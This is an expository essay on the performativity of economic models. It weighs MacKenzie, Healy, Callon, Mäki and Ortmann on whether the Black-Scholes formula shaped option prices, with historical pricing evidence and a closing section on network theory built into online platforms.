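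Some of this error would have occurred without gaming. The agencies estimated default rates from a period when house prices rose almost continuously and there was only one fairly mild recession. When house prices fell, even honestly chosen mortgages would have defaulted more often, and more of them at the same time. MacKenzie and Bamford reply that the 2006 assumptions were defensible given earlier experience, and that the assumptions failed so badly because people had used them to build securities that undermined them. The interviews make it very likely that gaming happened on a large scale, but they do not show how much of the hundredfold error it caused. To find out, a researcher would need to compare mortgages that went into these deals with similar ones from the same years that did not.

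Investment banks also used Gaussian copulas, with quite different effects. Their traders needed a value for each CDO to count its expected future profit towards that year's bonus, and accountants were more likely to accept a value from the model everyone else used. Several specialists who had helped develop the model told MacKenzie and Spears that they disliked it. Its correlation was supposed to be the same for every tranche of a pool, but they always needed a higher figure for the top tranche to match market prices. Unlike the early options traders, they treated this mismatch as a fault in the model and adjusted the model rather than trying to profit from the difference. Prices stayed close to the model's output largely because most banks used it with similar inputs, which MacKenzie and Spears compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy. These traders' departments lost large sums, but not enough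 to threaten the banks' survival, so MacKenzie and Spears reject the claim that the formula itself "killed Wall Street".

### A model adopted to prevent what it predicts

MacKenzie and Bamford include hedging and gaming in their classification of the mechanisms of counterperformativity, which they don't regard as complete. They also describe "deliberate counterperformativity", in which people use a model because they hope that using it will make the world less like the model.

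Their example comes from the Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between the buyer and the seller of every option traded on an American exchange. It protects itself by collecting deposits, called margin, from the firms that handle the trades, and it asks for more when prices become more volatile. Suppose it sets margin in proportion to the standard deviation of the last sixty days' returns. If returns have typically been about 1 per cent a day and the market then falls by 20 per cent, the standard deviation rises to about 2.8 per cent, and the required margin nearly triples overnight. Firms may have to sell assets to meet the requirement, which could push prices down again.

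The corporation therefore turned to a family of distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had recommended for finance in the 1960s. A number called alpha determines how fat their tails are. An alpha of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and lower values make extreme events more likely. The corporation's statisticians settled on about 1.65. They wanted to make catastrophes less likely by preventing sudden jumps in the required margin. Because the model already treats huge falls as fairly likely, one such fall hardly changes its estimates, so the margin stays fairly stable.

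MacKenzie learned of this reasoning from interviews in Chicago in 1999 and 2000, and he and Bamford don't show that it made the market calmer. The case is good evidence that people in finance anticipate their models' effects, but it isn't yet evidence of counterperformativity. If the policy worked, extreme falls would become rarer, and estimates of alpha from later data would move closer to 2. Someone who judged the model only by its fit might then recommend going back to the bell curve, and the large margin calls could return.

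## Whether the formula made itself true or was right already

Option prices in Chicago moved towards the Black-Scholes formula after traders began to use it. MacKenzie accepts that this before-and-after comparison cannot prove that their use of the formula caused the change. He also raises a rival explanation, that the formula may simply have been the right way to price an option and traders took a few years to learn it. In that case, MacKenzie writes, Barnesian performativity would be "an empty gloss" on a process that ordinary economics already describes.

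His answer is the volatility skew. If traders had learned the right price, they should have kept to it, but option prices have differed persistently from the formula since the crash of 1987. This is a good answer to the view that the formula was right for all time, but a weaker one to the view that it was about right until the crash gave people new reasons to be afraid.

### How wrong could a formula be?

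MacKenzie's thought experiment about an algebra mistake suggests that traders would soon have abandoned a formula that gave half or double the correct value. But smaller errors are harder for other traders to exploit.

In the earlier worked example, one-year calls on a $100 stock cost $16.70, $10.45 and $3.25 at strike prices of $90, $100 and $120. The formula gives $6.04 for the call with a strike price of $110. If that call cost less than $4.20, a trader could buy it together with the $90 call, sell two of the $100 calls, and have money left over that she could not lose, wherever the stock finished. If it cost more than $6.85, she could make a similar riskless profit by selling two of them and buying the $100 and $120 calls. At prices between $4.20 and $6.85, no trade of this kind works. If the call cost $5.50, she would have to hedge with the formula to profit from the difference between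 that price and $6.04, and the hedge is reliable only if the stock moves roughly as the model assumes.

Small errors in the formula are also hard to detect. MacKenzie repeats an example from Rubinstein's Chicago data, in which calls on the camera company Polaroid traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the stock apparently stayed at $37.50. Rubinstein asked which of these was the true equilibrium price. A formula that was wrong by 3 or 4 per cent would have been within the range of these trades.

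The thought experiment therefore rules out a badly wrong formula, but it does not show that only one formula could have lasted. Traders have kept to two different patterns for years at a time, a nearly flat line before the crash and a skew since.

### Healy's simple trick

Healy uses the same thought experiment against MacKenzie in *The Scottish Verdict*. He argues that the match between researchers' tests and spreaders' trades cannot explain the formula's success. If Black and Scholes had published a mistaken formula, spreaders would have traded on deviations from it, researchers would have tested for those deviations, and the match would have been just as close. But the spreaders would have lost money and soon corrected or dropped the formula. Healy concludes that the actual formula worked because it was "a genuine discovery about the institutions and rules of the financial markets".

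He does not think this makes performativity redundant. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a game in which whoever goes first can always win with a simple trick that nobody has noticed. Once somebody points it out, people can't go on playing as they did.

In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of twenty-one, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can always win by taking one match and then, after each of the opponent's turns, taking enough to bring the total for the two turns to four. This strategy worked before anyone discovered it, but two people who both know it have no reason to play. Healy thinks the options market changed in a similar way. Opportunities for spreading presumably existed before traders had the formula, and they tended to disappear once traders could find them.

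This is the most useful idea in the debate, because it shows that the formula could have been a discovery and also have changed prices. The comparison is weaker in one respect, though, because the rules of the match game guarantee that the trick will work, whereas no rule of the Chicago exchange guaranteed that a stock's volatility would stay constant or that its price would not jump. Black and Scholes proved that an option must have a certain price if those conditions hold. Their proof was as valid for options in 1873 as in 1973, but it gave no reason to think that the conditions held.

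The model's pricing method survived the crash, which gives Healy some support. MacKenzie writes that traders today would seldom use the original model directly as a guide. They still use its method, which prices an option by the cost of reproducing it with simpler assets. Because this method has outlasted the prices the model once produced, it looks more like a discovery than a convention.

### What traders knew before 1973

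If Black and Scholes only described how people already priced options, older prices should fit their formula. Traders already had workable methods. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, quotes a 1902 *Wall Street Journal* report that London dealers who sold a call would immediately buy half the shares it covered as a hedge. That is close to the correct hedge ratio for an option whose strike price is near the stock price.

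The London writer Leonard Higgins published pricing rules in the early twentieth century. According to Quantpedia's *Option Pricing Methods in the Late 19th Century*, he began with a straddle, a put and a call with the same strike price. He estimated its cost from past price movements, added a margin for risk and other markups, and then adjusted the price linearly for nearby strike prices. Suppose a one-month call on a $100 stock costs $2.88 at a strike price of $100, and the put costs the same. Ignoring interest, a rule of this kind takes 50 cents off the call for each dollar added to the strike price, so it gives $2.38 at $101. The Black-Scholes formula, with the 25 per cent volatility that matches the $2.88 price, gives $2.42. At $105 the rule gives 38 cents and the formula $1.10, and at $106 the rule gives a price below zero. Traders with such a rule could keep implied volatility nearly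 equal across strike prices close to the stock price, but not across those further away.

Haug and Taleb (2011) go much further in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, arguing that Black, Scholes and Merton only found a new argument for a formula that was already well known. They say traders had dealt with the stock's unknown expected return by using put-call parity, a relation between the prices of puts and calls.

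Someone who buys a call and sells a put with the same strike price will end up buying the stock at that price whether it rises or falls. The call price minus the put price must therefore equal the stock price minus the discounted strike price. In the worked example, the call costs $10.45 and the put $5.57. The difference is $4.88, which equals the stock price of $100 minus the discounted strike price of $95.12. If a trader prices both options by assuming that the stock will grow at 10 per cent a year, but discounts at 5 per cent, her call will cost $10.01 more than her put, and other traders can take $5.13 from her without risk on each pair. She can avoid this loss only by assuming that the stock will grow at the riskless rate. A trader could thus arrive at this central feature of the Black-Scholes formula without continuous hedging.

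But put-call parity connects only a put and a call with the same strike price. It doesn't limit the difference between the implied volatility at $90 and at $110. Haug and Taleb describe traders who change the volatility to suit the option, which they say contradicts the model. If the older rules were like this, they support MacKenzie's argument on balance, because traders who followed them had no reason to produce the nearly flat line of implied volatilities seen in the mid-1980s. The word "never" in Haug and Taleb's title is also too strong for the 1970s, when traders subscribed to Black's sheets and spreaders compared implied volatilities on the trading floor.

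### Prices from the 1870s

Mixon's main evidence comes from the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, a newspaper that printed brokers' quotes for one-month options most weeks from January 1873 to June 1875. He compared 17 stocks from these quotes, nearly all of them railroads, with the 20 stocks whose options traded most heavily in Chicago between 2001 and 2004. In the 1870s an option cost a fixed $1 a share plus commission, and the buyer and seller negotiated the strike price. A broker who quoted a call at "1 1/8" was offering a strike price $1.125 above the stock's current price. Calls on more volatile stocks had strike prices further above the current price.

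Brokers judged the differences in volatility between stocks well. Options on the steady New York Central railroad stock had an average implied volatility of 14 per cent, against 45 per cent for the volatile Erie stock. Differences in actual volatility accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in implied volatility between stocks, compared with 94 per cent in the modern sample.

The general level of option prices in the 1870s was far above what the formula gives. Implied volatility averaged 49.7 per cent, while the stocks' actual volatility averaged 24.7 per cent. The modern averages are 43.1 per cent implied and 37.8 per cent actual. At an implied volatility of 50 per cent, a one-month call on a $100 stock costs $5.75, but if the stock's actual volatility is 25 per cent, the call is worth $2.88. Buyers in the 1870s therefore paid about double what their options were worth, one of the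 two errors that MacKenzie thought could not last.

The overpricing lasted because few people could take advantage of it. A handful of rich men, such as the financier Russell Sage, wrote the options, and brokers resold them to small speculators. The speculators couldn't sell options themselves because nobody knew whether they would pay. MacKenzie had in mind an exchange where many traders could sell an overpriced option, and without those sellers a bad price can last for years.

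Mixon's data also bear on the flat line. He had one put and one call for each stock on each date, enough to show that the line sloped but not whether it curved. On average, puts had the higher implied volatility in some months and calls did in others, and the slope changed direction and then changed back within two and a half years. New York in the 1870s therefore had no steady flat line for anyone to discover. These were brokers' advertised quotes from a century before the Chicago exchange. The years just before 1973 would make a better comparison, but too few options then differed only in strike price. The line in Chicago also changed direction in the late 1970s, although the deviations were small by then.

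Mixon tracked options on McDonald's, one of the first 16 stocks in the Chicago market, from 1971 to 1990 to find out when the general level of option prices fell. Implied volatility exceeded actual volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards. Most of the fall came as soon as the exchange opened. Mixon concludes that Barnesian performativity occurred, but his evidence better fits his other conclusion, that the exchange itself was the main cause. The exchange allowed many more people to sell options, and it opened slightly before Black and Scholes's main paper appeared, so few traders could have been using the formula in the first weeks. However, McDonald's is only one stock, and Gladstein remembered finding calls priced well above the model's values on the first day.

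### Johannesburg warrants and Keynes's metals

Two more studies suggest that competition between sellers brought prices down. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, collected daily prices for warrants on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange between 1909 and 1922 and one broker's quotes for call options from 1908 to 1911. They found that investors had "an intuitive grasp" of what determines an option's price.

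The broker's options were usually too expensive. *A look at derivative trading before Black and Scholes* (2006), a blog post about an early version of the research, reports that 84 of 112 stocks had more than half of their options priced above the formula's values, and 18 of those had all of them priced above. The warrants, which investors traded on the exchange, were priced much more accurately. Moore and Juh compared them with derivatives traded on the same exchange between 2001 and 2003. The pricing errors were similar in size when Moore and Juh estimated volatility from past prices, and smaller for the earlier investors when they used the stocks' later volatility. They concluded that a competitive market had done more than the formula to bring prices to fair values.

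*Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton* (Chambers and Saleuddin, 2019) uses the investment records of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who traded options on metals in London between 1921 and 1931. The option prices differed from the formula's values by 15 per cent on average, about as much as in modern times. The studies of older stock options imply errors two or three times as large. Chambers and Saleuddin think the errors were smaller for metals partly because traders in that market could more easily sell both options and futures short.

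Traders in Johannesburg and London had come about as close to fair option prices without the formula, which weakens the claim that the formula brought prices down to that level. But both studies compared each price with the formula's value for an estimated volatility. They did not test whether options on the same asset with different strike prices implied the same volatility, and competition does not explain why they would. A seller with many rivals has to charge less for options in general, but she has no reason to base her prices for $90 and $110 strikes on the same volatility unless she, or somebody trading against her, has a formula that makes the two options comparable.

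### Did the crash end a phase or expose an error?

Brisset draws a different lesson from the skew, arguing in *On Performativity* that the model never became self-fulfilling. He calls the crash "empirical proof" that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the formula.

The argument depends on the difference between option prices and stock prices. Traders could bring option prices into line with the formula, but they could not make stocks move as it assumes, and stocks did not move that way before 1973, after 1987 or in between. Similarly, if all the insurers in a town charged the same premium for flood cover on every house, houses on the river bank would still be more likely to flood than houses on a hill. On Brisset's view, the crash exposed an error that had been there all along, and there was no performative phase for it to end.

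He is right about stock prices. Anyone who sold a put at the formula's price in September 1987 was relying on the behaviour of the stock market as well as on the habits of other traders.

The best reply to Brisset is that MacKenzie's claim of Barnesian performativity does not require the world to match the model in every respect. Option prices are part of what the model describes, and they moved closer to it. Brisset's argument also helps MacKenzie in one way. If the formula had been right about how stocks move, that could explain why option prices came to fit it. Since it was wrong, something else has to explain the fit, and traders' use of the formula is the best candidate.

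In the 1870s, implied volatility differed across strike prices. This counts against the objection that traders would have made the same mistake without the formula because few of them had lived through a crash as sudden as that of 1987. If inexperience were the cause, implied volatility should have been the same at every strike price in earlier markets too.

The formula may also have been useful without being true or making itself true. Wilmott, who had criticised the model for 15 years, defends it in *Science in Finance IX* as "remarkably robust" even when its assumptions fail. If he is right, traders before 1987 could profit from the formula because it was close enough on most days. That would explain why they kept using it, but not why the prices of options with different strike prices came into line with one another, so this explanation complements MacKenzie's account.

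Brisset's objection narrows the claim. In its performative phase, the model shaped option prices and, less certainly, some of the conditions for trading them, but not the movements of the underlying stocks.

### Other theories from finance

The options formula looks exceptional beside the other theories that MacKenzie and Healy examine. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller argued that, under ideal conditions, a company's total value does not depend on how much it borrows. If a company without debt is worth $100 million, an otherwise identical company with $40 million of debt should have shares worth $60 million, because investors who want more debt can borrow for themselves. Healy finds that the theory had no strong or immediate effect on practice, though it may later have made people less suspicious of corporate debt. MacKenzie adds that economists struggled to construct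 versions they could test, and without a test nobody can show that companies came to resemble the theory.

The Capital Asset Pricing Model had more effect. It gives each share a number called beta, which measures how strongly the share's returns respond to movements in the whole market. If the risk-free rate is 5 per cent and investors expect 11 per cent from the market, a share with a beta of 1.5 should have an expected return of 14 per cent. Firms calculated betas and sold them, and investors used the model to judge their fund managers. Yet Healy reports that the model fits the data only fairly well and that people's use of it has not improved the fit, which makes this a case of effective performativity but not Barnesian performativity. The exception is the growth of index funds, which brought investors' holdings closer to what the model describes without making it better at predicting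 returns.

The difference from options probably lies in what a trader can observe. A spreader can see at once that one option has a higher implied volatility than another, and she makes money when the two converge. But nobody can observe a share's expected return, so a trader who thinks it is too high for the share's beta may wait years to find out, and has no cheap way to guarantee a profit in the meantime. Richard Roll argued that nobody can test the model, because it refers to a portfolio of all risky assets, whose composition is unknown.

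According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect all available information, so investors cannot systematically earn more than their risk justifies. Economists who tested it found anomalies, such as unusually high returns on small companies' shares. Investors then traded on these anomalies, and MacKenzie reports that their trading often seems to have reduced or eliminated them. Healy notices that this pleases both sides. Supporters of the hypothesis can say that arbitrage works as they expected, and MacKenzie can say that the theory led investors to the gaps they closed. But some anomalies may have been chance patterns in old data, which would have faded even if nobody had traded on them. Others may reflect faults in the Capital Asset Pricing Model, which researchers normally used to decide what return a given risk justified.

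Some anomalies persisted after economists had identified them, which is a problem for both sides. Healy rightly does not count most of them as counterperformativity, because people did not cause them by using the theory. He allows one partial exception. A share's price tends to rise when the company joins a leading index such as the S&P 500, although investors learn nothing new about its business from this. Index funds must then buy the share, and the efficient-market hypothesis helped make these funds popular.

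### The spectrum auctions

In the American spectrum auctions, the dispute is over whether game theory made any difference. In 1993 Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission to auction licences for radio frequencies. Bidders wanted combinations of licences, since a telephone company gains more from Los Angeles if it also has San Diego. Game theorists, who study how people should act when the outcome depends on what others do, helped design an auction for bidders who wanted such combinations. Bidding on all the licences stayed open over many rounds, until nobody wanted to raise any bid.

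Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah argue in a chapter of *Do Economists Make Markets?* that telephone companies' interests explain the auction better than game theory does. The companies had hired many of the game theorists, who then recommended different rules. The theory did not single out one design, so the final rules depended heavily on bargaining and laboratory experiments.

That is good evidence that game theory did not determine the design, but the auction might still have turned out differently without it. For example, the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson saw that bidders would want to wait and watch their rivals. They proposed that a bidder who stopped bidding should lose the right to bid later, and the commission adopted such a rule. Companies can hire theorists to serve their interests and still end up with rules they would not have thought of themselves. Measuring the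 difference game theory made would require a similar auction designed without game theorists.

### Can a false theory fulfil itself?

Management scholars have argued about the same problem in a more general form. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2005), in *Economics Language and Assumptions*, claimed that economic theories can become self-fulfilling whether or not they were true to begin with. They were especially concerned with the assumption that people are self-interested, which they thought could spread through institutional design, social norms and language. For example, a company that assumes its staff will shirk may monitor them closely and pay only for work it can count. Employees who used to help their colleagues may then stop, and the managers will think they were right.

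Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, replied that reality and human nature limit which theories can become self-fulfilling. Their view is close to Healy's, and MacKenzie's thought experiment supports it. But these limits take effect much faster in some settings than in others. A trader who sells a $40 option for $20 will find out the same day, while a company that misjudges its staff may not find out for years, and may then blame the staff rather than its own judgment.

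The options market also suggests that "false" is too imprecise a word for this argument. The formula was wrong about how stock prices move, but the option prices it gave stayed within the limits set by arbitrage, and market prices matched them closely for years.

*When Do Theories Become Self-Fulfilling?* (Marti and Gond, 2018) examines the conditions under which a theory makes itself true. In its model, a theory first leads some people to experiment with a new practice. The experiments must then produce anomalies, or results that do not fit accepted practice, and these must persuade others to change what they do. The process can fail at any of these points. Chicago fits the sequence well. A few traders tried Black's sheets, made money that their colleagues' methods could not account for, and were copied by some of the people who had laughed at them. But the sequence explains how a practice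 spreads better than why a theory comes true. Portfolio insurance spread in much the same way in the 1980s, and its users probably helped to move prices away from the model.

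## What kind of claim performativity is

People who agree that traders' use of the Black-Scholes formula moved option prices towards those it predicted can still disagree about what kind of relation this is. In 2006 MacKenzie conceded that the thesis had caused "not a little confusion". Some philosophers think performativity is an unhelpful name for ordinary cause and effect, while Callon thinks it holds for all scientific knowledge. Which interpretation one chooses affects what evidence could count against the thesis.

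### Saying and causing

Someone who says "I apologise" in the right circumstances has thereby apologised. Mäki, in *Performativity*, calls this relation constitution and contrasts it with causation, in which one event brings about another. He argues that publishing an economic model constitutes nothing in the economy. Any effect on the economy comes through people learning the model, calculating with it, persuading their colleagues and risking money on it.

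Austin made a similar distinction. A speaker who says "I'll shoot you" threatens someone in saying it, and may also alarm them by saying it. The threat is part of the speech act, but the alarm is a further effect that a brave listener may not feel. Mäki thinks the effects of economics are like the alarm. He adds that a speaker fully performs an act such as promising. Someone who promises to pay €100 tomorrow has not promised €75, or payment next week. Barnesian performativity comes in degrees, because it requires only that the world become more like the model.

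The options case mostly supports Mäki. Publishing the Black-Scholes paper did not itself set the price of any option. Black had to calculate his price sheets, traders had to buy them, and a trader who saw a call selling for $8.03 had to notice that the formula gave $6.04 and offer to sell. When another trader answered "done", that word constituted a contract. But it would have made an equally binding contract at any other price, and the formula influenced the price only through the earlier steps. Mäki accepts that such a causal chain contains constitutive links. He objects that sociologists who call the whole chain performative can no longer pick those links out.

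Implied volatility is a less obvious constitutive link. Without the Black-Scholes formula, an option would still have a price but no implied volatility. But having the formula does not make implied volatility the same at every strike price. Spreaders flattened it across strike prices by trading.

Mäki concludes that ordinary causal language can describe how economics affects the economy, and MacKenzie has little reason to disagree. MacKenzie's test for effective performativity compares a process with and without the use of economics, which, as Mäki points out, is a way of testing a causal claim. A realist can also accept Barnesian performativity, because it allows a model to become a true description. Mäki is more convincing about the word "performativity", but his objection doesn't weaken MacKenzie's evidence.

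### Callon's operating instructions

Callon is further from this ordinary realism. *What Does It Mean to Say That Economics Is Performative?* (Callon 2007) begins with a puzzle from the economists Gerald Faulhaber and William Baumol, who in 1988 traced the history of nine innovations connected with economics, including the Black-Scholes formula. Many economists believe that competition already forces firms to do what is best for them. If so, the discovery of a pricing formula should change firms' behaviour no more than Newton's laws changed the way apples fall. Faulhaber and Baumol replied that competition had not led firms to anticipate later discoveries in engineering and physics, and they saw no reason why it should do better with economics.

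Callon compares a scientific statement to the operating instructions for a video recorder, which are meaningless without the machine but which the owner needs in order to use it. A theory likewise works only as part of an agencement, together with the people, equipment and institutions it requires. In a textbook, marginalist analysis, which looks at the cost or benefit of one more unit, needs only a few assumptions about curves. But an electricity company that wants to set prices with it needs meters that record when each customer uses power.

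On this view, marginalist analysis doesn't work in a country without such meters, but it isn't false there. Callon therefore prefers to speak of a theory's success or failure instead of its truth. He would rather say of the Black-Scholes formula that "the world it supposes has become actual" than that it became true.

Callon also denies that this is a self-fulfilling prophecy. If shared belief were enough, any formula would do, even one that linked share prices to sunspots. He thinks such a formula would last "no more than a second", because nobody could build an arrangement that connected the two. He adds that the Black-Scholes formula failed in 1987 because it could not cope with events, not because traders had lost faith in it. The second argument is better. An exchange could easily connect share prices to sunspots by installing a screen that showed prices calculated from the latest sunspot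 count. Traders would probably ignore it, because anyone who used it would lose money to people who looked at companies' profits. That reason is closer to MacKenzie's point about arbitrage than to a point about equipment.

Callon and MacKenzie differ most clearly on failure. Callon writes that refutation, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for showing a theory false, is another name for counterperformativity. He mentions a badly calculated boat as an example of what can go wrong. MacKenzie and Bamford call counterperformativity "a very particular form of misfire", in which people who use a model undermine its assumptions. If a boat sinks because its designer miscalculated, Callon can call this counterperformativity, but MacKenzie can't, because the designer's calculations did not change how water behaves. Portfolio insurance would qualify under both definitions if the insurers' selling deepened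 the crash.

The broader version has the advantages of applying to physics and biology as well as economics and of encouraging researchers to look for disputes over the conditions a theory needs. For example, Leland and Rubinstein proposed "sunshine trading", in which portfolio insurers would announce their sales in advance so that other traders would not mistake them for a reaction to bad news. Callon argues that this would have given the formula a more suitable environment, but the Chicago exchanges opposed it and imposed their own solution. Someone who measured only the gap between prices and the formula could have missed this dispute.

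But if success is the only standard, it is hard to ask whether the formula was already right before anyone built a market around it. Callon can say that the formula's world has become actual when prices fit it, and that this world is no longer actual when they stop fitting, but neither statement explains the change. MacKenzie's version covers far fewer cases, though price data could have shown that it was wrong.

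In *Elaborating the notion of performativity*, Callon credits the social study of science and technology with a third way between realism and relativism. It isn't clear that the example of electricity meters requires one, because a realist can say that marginalist pricing works if a company can measure when people use electricity, and fails otherwise.

The history of American farm statistics gives a better idea of what Callon may have in mind. Didier (2007), in *Do Statistics "Perform" Economy?*, describes a statistician who collected the addresses of Michigan pickle manufacturers and figures on acreage and yields per acre, then put together a questionnaire. Only after this work could anyone give a total for the state's pickles. In that sense, the statisticians gave the pickles the new property of being countable as a group. They did not choose the totals and averages, though, and the results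 often surprised them. Didier is wary of the word "performativity" because it suggests that language produces the effects, when no wording on a questionnaire could stop the rain or keep pests off the wheat.

### What does the formula refer to?

Jakob Ortmann (2026), in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, thinks Mäki has misread Austin. Austin first separated performative utterances from statements of fact, but gave up the distinction because stating a fact is also doing something. For example, an epidemiologist who says that each infected person is infecting more than one other may be warning a government. Austin also discussed the effects people bring about by speaking, so Ortmann sees nothing wrong with using Austin's term for the effects of economics, as long as those who use it specify which effects they mean.

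He also criticizes the sociologists. Callon defines a discourse as performative if it helps to construct the reality it describes, and two pages later writes that "all science is performative". Ortmann points out that these claims conflict, because some science doesn't change what it describes. For example, Pluto itself didn't change when astronomers stopped classifying it as a planet, although textbooks did.

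Ortmann's own classification depends on what a statement changes. He calls a statement or model generically performative if circulating it has any effect on the world, which is a broader use of "generic" than MacKenzie's. It is reflexively performative if it affects what it refers to in a way that makes the statement or model more or less accurate. It is constitutively performative if making the statement creates the thing it refers to, as with "I resign". These categories correspond to degrees of what he calls referent malleability, which is how far making or spreading a statement changes the thing it refers to in a way that affects whether the statement is true. Pluto has no malleability, a resignation has complete malleability, and reflexive cases fall in between.

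The one-year call from the earlier worked example illustrates all three. Under Black and Scholes's ideal conditions, with a volatility of 20 per cent, it is worth $10.45. This conditional statement stays true whatever traders do, so its referent is not malleable. But traders who believe the claim "Calls like this sell for about $10.45 in Chicago", or who use Black's sheets, may bring prices closer to that figure. And if two traders agree on $10.45, the words that close the deal create the sale they refer to.

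Ortmann suggests that the Black-Scholes formula may be only generically performative, since it perhaps never referred to a real market. On this reading, the formula gives the price that would be consistent with certain assumptions, and it remains correct if traders ignore it. But he notes that Black and Scholes also tested it against actual prices, which makes sense only if it was meant to describe them. He accepts that people can use the same model both to describe prices and to work out what follows from its assumptions.

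Healy and MacKenzie disagree about the formula, but they can both be right because their views apply to different statements. Healy's view that the formula was a discovery is safest when applied to the conditional statement, while MacKenzie's view that traders made it truer applies to the description of Chicago prices. The assumption that stock prices follow a random walk is a third statement, which portfolio insurers probably made less true for a day in October 1987.

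Ortmann also criticizes MacKenzie's classes. Traders are part of the market, so the market changes in at least one respect as soon as they start using a model, which makes it hard to see how generic performativity could occur without effective performativity. The solution is to specify which outcome the model is said to affect. If a loan officer decides by instinct and runs the house-price formula afterwards, the officer's routine has changed, but the same people still get loans.

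Malleability extends beyond human affairs. Ortmann cites the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who argues that people's distinction between tame and untamed wolves affected how the animals evolved and eventually led to the domestic dog. So Callon is right that a classification can change something that has no beliefs about the classification.

### Four things a description can change

*The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), which MacKenzie co-wrote, gives a much wider definition of performativity than his earlier ones. It reviews six decades of writing on the subject, including 3,532 works with the word in their titles, and defines performativity as a "representational intervention", in which someone describes devices, actors, representations or networks and thereby changes at least one of them. Koray Caliskan, another co-author, explains in *How Performativity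 Works Across Disciplines* (2026) that the term had risked becoming a vague slogan, so they wanted to ask in each case "what exactly is being changed?"

Research on performativity describes changes to devices, actors, representations and networks. In the cotton trade, the change is often to a device, such as the non-binding "rehearsal prices" that Caliskan found merchants using to test a buyer's interest before the real bargaining. The philosopher Judith Butler's work on gender is about actors. She argues that people become men and women of a particular kind by repeatedly following norms. National income statistics changed a representation by helping to turn "the economy" into a single object that governments could measure. Unal and colleagues use the options exchange as an example of a changed network, because a shared model gave traders there a common way to discuss and negotiate prices.

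They insist that "only representations can be performative". When a trader sells an option, the term applies only to the model or description that influenced the sale, not to the sale itself. This restriction is useful because it excludes most of what people do. Their four categories are less sharp, and they accept that the categories overlap. For example, Black's sheets look like devices, so the options case could belong in that category too.

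A more serious weakness of the new definition is that a description can count as performative without becoming more accurate, or even changing the thing it describes. Mäki had asked whether sociologists should also say that physics performs bridges, since engineers use physics and this makes a difference. He meant the question to sound absurd. Under this definition, though, an engineer's drawing of a bridge does seem to be performative, because it describes a structure and leads people to build it. If a case fits the definition, we know that a description had an effect, but not whether the effect brought the world closer to the description.

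### The triviality charge

If people "perform" every social practice, then it is uninformative to say that they perform a market. Unal and colleagues share this worry and compare the slogan "everything is being performed" to the loose talk of social construction in the 1980s and 1990s. Healy noticed that the strength of the thesis can also depend on who hears it. Sociologists tend to hear it as a debunking of economics, but if economists object, MacKenzie can honestly reply that he never explicitly said anything so strong. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) make a related complaint about Callon. They take him to claim that people can make economic theory true by construction, but conclude that the research shows only that economics, in a very loose sense of the word, helps to build markets.

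A fair way to judge the charge that performativity is unfalsifiable is to ask what evidence would show a given version to be false. Callon's statement that all science is performative is hard to test, since it fits both a theory's success and its failure. The claim that economics shapes markets is no easier to test under his very broad definition of economics.

The charge doesn't quite apply to MacKenzie's generic performativity, which is false of any formula that nobody uses. Effective performativity is more informative, provided the researcher names an outcome and has some idea of what would have happened otherwise. The same is true of specific claims that use the 2025 definition, such as the claim that a ranking changed how law schools behave.

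The debunking version isn't trivial either. It holds that economic theories succeed only because people put them into practice. This is hard to believe of the options formula because of the limits set by arbitrage.

Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity escape this objection most clearly, because they require a model's use to change the gap between model and world in a particular direction. Ortmann's reflexive performativity also escapes it, once the researcher has said what the model refers to. If Rubinstein had found large and lasting differences in implied volatility between strike prices in the late 1970s, MacKenzie could not have called the options formula a Barnesian success.

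## How network theory was built into online platforms

Sociologists who write about performativity usually study economists. In *The Performativity of Networks*, Healy argues that a branch of sociology, social network analysis, has also changed what it describes. It treats people or organisations as points joined by ties, such as friendship or trade, and looks for patterns in those ties. Since the late 1990s, programmers have built its ideas into websites that billions of people use, and Healy thinks some ideas may have become truer as a result.

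### A supply of data

According to Healy, a model needs a strong theory, methods that work in different settings, and a supply of data in the form the model uses to take hold. Finance theory had all three when the Chicago options exchange opened. Network analysis at that time had a theory and methods but very little data.

Markets produce suitable data in the ordinary course of business. Every sale has a price, and companies calculate their profits and losses whether or not economists use the figures. Healy quotes the economist Duncan Foley, who contrasted this with physics and biology, where researchers must devise instruments to measure what they study. Healy adds that economic numbers only seem ready-made, because people first had to settle how to keep accounts, sometimes after political conflict.

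Before online platforms, friendships left no systematic record. If two colleagues had lunch together every Tuesday in 1975, a sociologist who wanted to know had to ask them. Mapping a whole group meant finding out about every possible pair. A group of 18 people has 153 pairs, and a town of 10,000 has about 50 million.

Harrison White's research group at Harvard wanted to explain the structure of whole societies. Its blockmodels sorted people into positions by their pattern of ties. For example, two nurses who work on different wards and never meet hold the same position if both take instructions from doctors and look after patients. But four of the five applications in a 1976 paper by White, Scott Boorman and Ronald Breiger had fewer than 25 cases each, including one with 18 monks. Healy has some sympathy for sociologists who wondered whether such small groups needed so much mathematics.

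Digital records removed this obstacle. When one user of a website adds another as a friend, the site stores two names and a time, the data a network analyst needs. The largest data sets grew from a few hundred people to tens of millions, and then to billions with Facebook.

### Advice, recommendations and rankings

Network ideas first spread as advice. Healy lists business paperbacks from around 1980 onward, with titles such as *Networking: the Great New Way for Women to Get Ahead*. Consultants also sold firms maps of who talked to whom. In 1984 Boorman told the *Washington Post* that a manager who feared some engineers were about to leave and start a rival firm could look for warning signs in phone and email patterns. These were all examples of generic performativity, whether or not they changed anyone's network.

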